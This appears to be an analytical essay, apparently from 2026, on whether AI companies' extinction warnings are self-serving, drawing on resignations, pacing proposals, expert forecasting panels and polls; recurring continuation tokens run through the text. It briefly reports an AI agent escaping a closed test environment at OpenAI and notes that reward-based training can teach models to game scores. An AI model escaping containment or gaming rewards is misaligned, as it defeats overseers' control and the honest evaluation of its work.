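Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their thesis. In September 2025 they wrote that AI research was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that they would be more likely to be wrong if it were achieved. By November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) had announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but now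 put more weight on reforming the institutions that cause delays, for instance by finding ways to test drugs faster.

In its first experiments, the group asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The group plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

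## Do the warnings and promises serve the people who make them?

Most of the people who make claims about AI's future also build AI, sell it or invest in it. Critics argue that these interests explain the claims, and that talk of godlike machines benefits the speaker whether it is a promise or a warning. They say that such talk

- raises valuations, because investors forgive losses at a company that may be building humanity's last invention
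- attracts recruits who want to do historic work
- invites regulation that established companies can afford and challengers can't
- draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as software that times warehouse workers' bathroom breaks.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Cork, makes most of this case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). His best example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees who had joined a company that talked of saving humanity threatened to leave unless Altman came back. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them all, and the board gave way. O'Sullivan concludes that people set such talk aside when it conflicts with profit, although loyalty to a well-liked boss would also explain the employees' threat.

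People close to the companies partly confirm the claim about recruits. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the doomsday scenarios as science fiction and says they help the labs hire "certain types of folks" (Gulf News, *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*). Amodei has written that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

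Critics disagree about whether the people making these claims believe them. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat doom and utopia as two kinds of hype for the same product, because both make ordinary automation sound far more powerful than it is. That was easier to argue before AI systems proved famous open conjectures. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put more weight on ideology. In a 2024 paper, they trace the pursuit of AGI to overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to calculate how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). They trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. On this account, the problem is what many AGI builders sincerely believe.

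The critics also disagree about how much regulation the companies want. O'Sullivan thinks they want very little, while the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* complains that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". If asking for rules and resisting them both count as proof of self-interest, nothing a company does about regulation could count against the charge. It would be easier to test the claim that companies will favour rules that burden their rivals more than themselves.

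### Why costly acts count for more

A worried essay is weak evidence of worry, because someone who was only selling might write one too. Suppose you think it equally likely that an executive is sincere or cynical. If 80% of sincere executives would write such an essay and 60% of cynical ones would, reading it should raise your estimate that this one is sincere only to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

Suppose 10% of sincere researchers would quit and give up their shares, but only 1% of cynical ones would. A resignation then raises the estimated chance that a researcher is sincere from 50% to about 91%. Staying lowers it only to about 48%, because most sincere researchers stay too. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an act is strong evidence of sincerity only if cynics are much less likely to do it.

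### The people who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. By leaving, he gave up shares he could soon have owned in a company that went public in November. He kept his shares in OpenAI, the other company he accused.

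Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that some supporters of faster AI development see Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided alone and then asked friends and safety advocates for advice. Nonprofits that have long warned about AI did spread his message quickly, and he became famous. But he accused two of the biggest companies of recklessness, which would be a strange way to help them, and former colleagues didn't remember him as especially vocal about safety.

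Coxon also rejected the hype charge, writing that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone down their fears for the press, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If the fear were mainly marketing, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, but he had little to gain from inventing it. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, which a person out to damage the company would probably have left out.

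The next day his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger doesn't seem to have left. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives his job as Alignment Science Lead, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* describes only Coxon as departing. He therefore gave up less by speaking than he would have by resigning. Still, although talk of extinction might advertise a product's power, admitting the lack of a safety plan is an odd way to promote a company two months before a share sale.

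Other departures vary in how strongly they suggest that people believe the warnings. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for the evaluator METR. Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits* reports that Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind and warned that AI could "kill us all". Axios notes that people who left Google over safety had worked there for years and presumably already owned their shares, so they gave up less. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October over its safety culture. But according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he isn't especially worried about extinction, so his resignation is evidence of carelessness at OpenAI rather than of belief that AI could wipe out humanity.

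### The call for a slower pace

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call to "pace the frontier". He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

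Asking everyone to slow down together reveals little about motive. A chief executive who feared AI would ask for it, because slowing down alone could give a less careful competitor the lead, but so would one who wanted to protect his own lead. Musk's three-word comment also reveals little, because it required no sacrifice from him. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". From outside, an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel, and the Financial Express reports that within a week a lawsuit in California alleged that the companies had broken antitrust law.

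The promise to admit evaluators is a better test of sincerity, since outsiders might find something embarrassing. METR examined Anthropic from August to October and was free to publish its main conclusions. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information removed could speed up other developers. A company would want to keep such information secret whether it feared a dangerous race or was protecting its trade secrets. So the redactions count less against Anthropic's sincerity than the access counts for it.

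At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also slowed down on its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and related work. Anthropic would also test a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to make the next generation more capable. That is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60–90 days or so that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

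*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog and the harshest criticism of these measures, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either delay. The blogger accepts that the company delayed something, because it had already listed the pretraining delay as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, and its share price rose on the day Amodei's essay came out. A stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. Whatever Amodei intended, the essay also worked as an advertisement. It mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs built with Claude's help, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

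The same blogger argues that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly come close to product launches and fundraising. The September essay came 10 days before a new model, and the November one came 11 days after the company's stock market debut. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a company has one launch or financing event a month, about three quarters of all dates fall within 11 days of one.

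A leaked draft bill is more damaging. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had been promoting it in Congress before it became public in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full text surfaced, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change that last part. By late November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and careless companies to stay liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Self-interest explains the draft better than it explains the later position, and the timing suggests that publicity contributed to the change.

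Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to exempt smaller ones. That makes the simplest version of the regulatory-capture charge hard to defend. A well-funded challenger could still suffer, because audits and security cost about the same whether a company is rich or struggling. The waiting period, by contrast, would hold back whichever company had the newest and most capable model, and rivals could use the time to catch up.

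### Limits on superintelligence

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Without those details, a company could easily make this promise whether or not it was sincere.

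OpenAI says it made a sacrifice in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Outsiders mostly have to take its word for that. They can, however, see the figures that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November on how well its models predict text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Pachocki acknowledging that these figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. That is a real disadvantage, but the figures also show investors that the newest models have improved sharply.

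OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on this measure, called perplexity. A model that is as unsure of the next word as someone choosing between eight equally likely words has a perplexity of eight, and a better model has a lower one. Researchers often use a related number called loss, which also falls as prediction improves. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. However, he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it doesn't register what models learn in later training, when they practise tasks and receive rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models:

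| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reward-based training, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores.

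Kaplan has an interest here, since Anthropic had already adopted versions of two of the other measures he would add: resident auditors and a wait before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. The capability scores also come from an index that Anthropic uses internally. But Kaplan's objection is sound whatever his motive. The loss figures are OpenAI's own, and Mowshowitz, who works for neither company, had already objected that the measure misses at least half the picture.

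### Interests on the reassuring side

Jensen Huang sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown could cost Nvidia a lot of money. When he calls predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense", he says what his shareholders would want to hear. He would presumably say the same if he had studied the question and found no danger, so we can infer little about his motive from the remark. He has also said that he admired Coxon's courage but considered predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

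Mark Zuckerberg's manifesto, which plays down the danger from AI and warns against concentrated control instead, raises the same difficulty. Meta supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and strict limits on powerful AI would threaten that strategy. But O'Sullivan, who distrusts the whole industry, also fears concentrated power, and so does Amodei.

Huang's example also counts against the charge that extinction warnings are hype. Nvidia profits from high expectations of AI as much as any company does, so if such warnings reliably raised valuations, he would have good reason to repeat them. A critic could answer that fear helps Anthropic sell its products because its brand is caution, whereas Nvidia sells to everybody. That is plausible, but it would mean that a general interest in talking up AI doesn't predict what a company will say about extinction.

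The worries are also older than the companies, going back at least to I. J. Good. Commercial interest can help explain why these worries spread so widely after 2022, but not where they came from.

### When a speaker's motive matters

Motive matters most when listeners have to take someone's word. Hubinger's 10% is mainly testimony, since outsiders can't recalculate it, so it is reasonable to ask what he knows and what he stands to gain. Huang's reassurance is also testimony unless he gives reasons. Kaplan gave an argument with figures that others can check, so its merit doesn't depend on his motives. The redactions in METR's report make part of its argument testimony too, because readers can't inspect the evidence and have to trust METR's reading of it.

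People with a stake in the debate can also mislead by choosing which arguments to publish, even if each one is sound. A company might release every experiment in which it fixed a misaligned model and withhold the failures. Each paper could be correct while the collection gave a false impression. Evaluators who can see unpublished work can partly correct this if they can report what the company left out.

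Finally, people can sincerely believe something because it suits them. Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He told Axios that this sometimes looks like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, and that it helps justify pushing ahead. The claim that AI is dangerous is separate from the claim that they must therefore build it before someone worse does. The second claim gives employees who fear AI a reason to keep well-paid jobs. The resignations are good evidence that some insiders sincerely believe the first claim, but they don't support the second.

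## What do experts forecast when asked for numbers?

In mid-2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave numerical forecasts of both the dangers and the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, describes more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and to 1,400 members of the public.

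Most of the forecasts below depend on how capable AI is by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it beats people at most mental and physical work, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The median expert gave these figures:

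| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (79 now) | 85 | 95 |

### A catastrophe that most people survive

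The risk figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which defines an AI catastrophe as AI directly causing, within five years, the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive. That would be over 800 million deaths, a much larger share of humanity than died in the Second World War, but nine in ten people could survive. The panel's 10% forecast for 2100 is therefore not a forecast of extinction. It also leaves out a takeover in which AI gained permanent control without killing many people, so the panel's estimate for an existential catastrophe could be lower or higher than 10%.

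The 10% forecast is also conditional on rapid progress. With rapid rather than slow progress, the forecast risk is five times as high over the century and more than twelve times as high over the years to 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said this was because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a huge one happened. The typical expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

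Most experts think smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters put the chance at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasters mostly expect such an event to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

The panel also considered whether AI would help authoritarian governments. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, and the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. But if AI progresses rapidly, the experts see about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then, because AI makes surveillance, censorship and repression easier. That is five times the chance they give to a mass-death catastrophe by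 2050, a decade later. These forecasts give people who worry mainly about who will control AI at least as much reason for concern as people who worry about being killed by it.

### Longer lives, but not happier ones

The benefits in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The panel's experts assumed that by 2030 AI could do years of research in days, yet they expected a life expectancy of 95 some 70 years later. An extra 16 years of life would be a large gain, but 95 is far below the lifespan of about 150 that Amodei thinks possible after 5–10 years of powerful AI.

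Life expectancy here is calculated from the death rates of a single year, so a cure for cancer that reached everyone in the 2040s would raise it long before 2100. The experts must therefore doubt that such cures will come, or that most people will get them. Their written reasons suggest that access is a large part of their doubt. Many thought poverty and weak health systems, rather than a lack of new drugs, would keep people dying of malaria and tuberculosis, though some thought AI might reduce that poverty.

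If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. An economy growing at 5% doubles in 14 years, rather than the 35 it takes at 2%. The experts also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. They expect developing economies to grow by close to 6%, about as fast as in the 2000s. That is less than a third of the 20% in Amodei's "dream scenario". Some argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and stop poorer ones from using it to catch up, as they usually have.

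The panel expects almost no change in how satisfied people are with their lives. When pollsters ask people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44, and most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 are only 5.5–5.6, however fast AI improves. Forecasters pointed out that the average hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. But that might mean the measure is too insensitive to show even a utopian improvement. It also takes no account of how long people live, so 16 more years of life at the same level of satisfaction would not raise it.

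### How likely is rapid progress?

The panel's best-known figure for this comes from its first survey, in 2025, which asked what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these answers as probabilities, but corrected its wording after readers pointed out that they are predicted shares of a vote. Someone could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and also sure that most of the panel won't, so an answer of 23% doesn't mean a 23% chance that most of the panel will choose it.

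If the percentages are treated as rough probabilities anyway, the remaining 49% goes to a moderate scenario. The institute's summary gives no catastrophe forecast for that one, but it presumably lies between the slow and rapid figures of 2% and 10%. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would then be between

0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% ≈ 4%

and

0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% ≈ 8%.

This is only a rough calculation because it mixes averages with medians from different surveys, but it shows how much of the 10% depends on assuming rapid progress.

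The panel's forecast for AGI is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Under that condition, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The overall chance of AGI is therefore about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 20% by 2039.

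This is hard to reconcile with the 23% for rapid progress by 2030. AI that surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks would probably meet the definition of AGI, so it shouldn't be more likely by 2030 than AGI is by 2039. Some of the mismatch comes from the voting question, and some arises because "rapid" only has to be the closest of three descriptions. Still, the same people may give quite different answers about similar events when the questions are posed differently.

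### Economists on growth and jobs

In a separate study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the probability of each scenario. They ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance that the rapid scenario would best match the world in 2030, and a 47% chance for the moderate one.

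Weighing all the possibilities for AI, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above most official forecasts. If AI progress is rapid, the growth forecast for 2050 rises to 3.5%. An extra percentage point of growth each year would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050. With rapid progress, the richest tenth of households would also own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

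The forecast for jobs is milder than the scenario might suggest. The share of adults who work or are looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs, and an ageing population would presumably account for much of the rest.

The economists forecast that more than half of adults would still be in the labour market 20 years after machines had overtaken people at most tasks. The scenario describes what AI can do, so they had to judge how quickly businesses would use it, and many cited the decades that earlier technologies needed. Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which machines learn every task, end with wages collapsing, but the labour-force figure doesn't measure pay. People who can't afford to stop working would still count, even if their wages had halved.

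The economists were also very unsure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives their 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress as 1% to 7%. At the bottom of that range, the economy would grow more slowly than it does today, despite the rapid progress in AI. Karger and his colleagues found that experts disagree more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

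Economists are less likely than the public to support a universal basic income or a job guarantee. About 72% of economists support retraining for workers, 37% a basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Among the public, 48% support a basic income and 57% a job guarantee.

### Why surveys give such different numbers

The most often quoted figure for extinction comes from an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered it. Assuming machines can eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The average was 9%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

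About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 39% faster.

Small differences in wording changed the answers. Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They asked others how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI. The median answer was 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one. But the narrow outcome can't be more likely than the broad one, because any catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to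 imagine.

Forecasts of dates were even less stable. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to do every *occupation* by 2116. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one forecast in the previous survey, only 14 months before.

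Critics have suggested that people who worry about AI were more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method by the group behind the survey, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted took part. The most convincing reply is that researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Committed worriers therefore probably didn't produce the number, but it partly reflects the guesses of people who had hardly considered the question. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but had not released the results when it published the *FAQ*.

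A University College London survey seems to contradict this. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% of responses mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment or control. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, ahead of other misuse, misinformation and job losses. Karanam concludes that extinction isn't what most researchers worry about.

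That is true of their main worry, but it doesn't show that they think the risk is tiny. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The earlier survey found the same order of concerns. In it, 86% of the researchers thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario listed. AI Impacts also notes that University College London's survey had a response rate of only 4%.

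People who work on preventing catastrophes give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people who already thought these risks were worth devoting their careers to, so high estimates were likely. The question also covered every cause, not just AI, and respondents interpreted disempowerment differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance that humans would lose power for good. Others wouldn't call it disempowerment if AI was in charge but human values still shaped the future.

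The lower the bar for a catastrophe, the more alarming the headline. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy would each qualify. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in five years would be at least

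1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The LEAP experts were far less pessimistic about an event with an even lower threshold. They gave a 62% chance that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that this would happen by 2031 if it happened, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The risks in the MIT study surely overlap, and losses from fraud could add up to $100 billion without any single event, but I doubt this explains the whole difference. Asking people to rate 24 dangers one at a time probably produces a higher total than asking once about all of them.

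| Who answered | What they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines surpass people at every task | 5% |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
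| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

### Four months of argument

The tournament in the table was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The same people gave very different forecasts depending on how the risk was defined. The AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, but only a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters gave about 2% and 0.38%. If the LEAP experts also thought extinction was four to six times less likely than catastrophe, their 10% for catastrophe would imply about 2% for extinction.

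*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. If a few missing facts had caused the disagreement, the forecasts should have moved closer together. Some participants said afterwards that they had run out of energy by the time the two groups met, and that written comments were a poor way to argue about something so complicated.

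The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and AI risk is a major concern in that movement. Their median therefore doesn't represent the view of AI researchers in general. Their ties to the movement don't make them wrong, since people who conclude that a danger is serious often join others who think so.

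### How good are the forecasters?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

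The experts clearly did better on these four measures, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were in the short run and how much long-term risk they saw. Being right about mathematics benchmarks is therefore a much better reason to trust someone's view of how fast AI will improve than to trust their view of what happens afterwards, including whether humans go extinct.

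More recent forecasts of AI's abilities have also been too low. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts expected eight-hour tasks at that success rate around 2030. If this measure kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November for a similar measure, it would have reached eight hours around October 2026.

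Forecasts have erred in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who made forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, underestimated companies' revenue, and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Still, panels of experts have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, so the rapid scenario probably deserves more weight than it got in 2025. Giving it more weight would raise the forecasts of both catastrophe and longer lives.

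Forecasts of very small probabilities can also depend on the answer format. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of dying from lightning. Experts are more used to probabilities and often have a number in mind already, so the format probably affects them much less. But Ezra Karger, who led the tournament research, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody really knows how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

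*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments shouldn't rely on these numbers. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and there is no accepted theory for calculating its likelihood.

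AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts aren't very reliable, but replies that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that leaves AI unregulated is also acting on a guess about the risk, usually an unstated one. The surveys have disproved the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously. The numbers are good enough to show that many informed people think the danger is real, but they aren't precise enough to justify a policy that makes sense at a 5% risk and not at 3%.

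Waiting won't settle whose extinction forecast is better either. The tournament's AI experts gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction by AI this century, and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%. If people are still here in 2100, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03 (0.996 ÷ 0.97). The forecasts about democracy, growth and smaller disasters are easier to test, and some could be proved wrong within ten years.

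## What does the public believe, and how do politicians use these claims?

Many people outside the industry also take the danger seriously, at least when pollsters ask about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The subject was in the news because Coxon had resigned from Anthropic three weeks earlier, and Amodei and Altman had since called for a slower pace.

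People can be concerned about extinction from AI without expecting it. In mid-September, the research firm Public First asked Americans for Politico how great a risk there was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups add up to 63%, but one person might call a 1% chance "moderate" and another a 30% chance. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll with a higher threshold, in which 27% of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

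Concern is well below Quinnipiac's 73% when the question doesn't mention AI. YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In July, Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and fewer than 1% named computers or technology.

| Poll of Americans | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
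| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First, 2,064 adults, September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| The Argument, 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
| YouGov | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
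| Gallup, 1,200 adults, July 2026 | "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" | Under 1% name computers or technology |

Even people who expect AI to cause human extinction rarely treat it as a political priority. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2% thought extinction likely and included it. Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction therefore gave AI priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These numbers are small and rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to what people wanted politicians to work on.

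These voters may think extinction is far off, or that they can't do anything about it. Some may also have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered. The September warnings could have made AI a higher priority, but Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) suggests that it still isn't the highest. In Pew's survey of 5,062 American adults between 28 September and 4 October, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, and about as many were about people being unable to find jobs, but 74% were very concerned about gas and energy prices.

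### Harm, benefit and jobs

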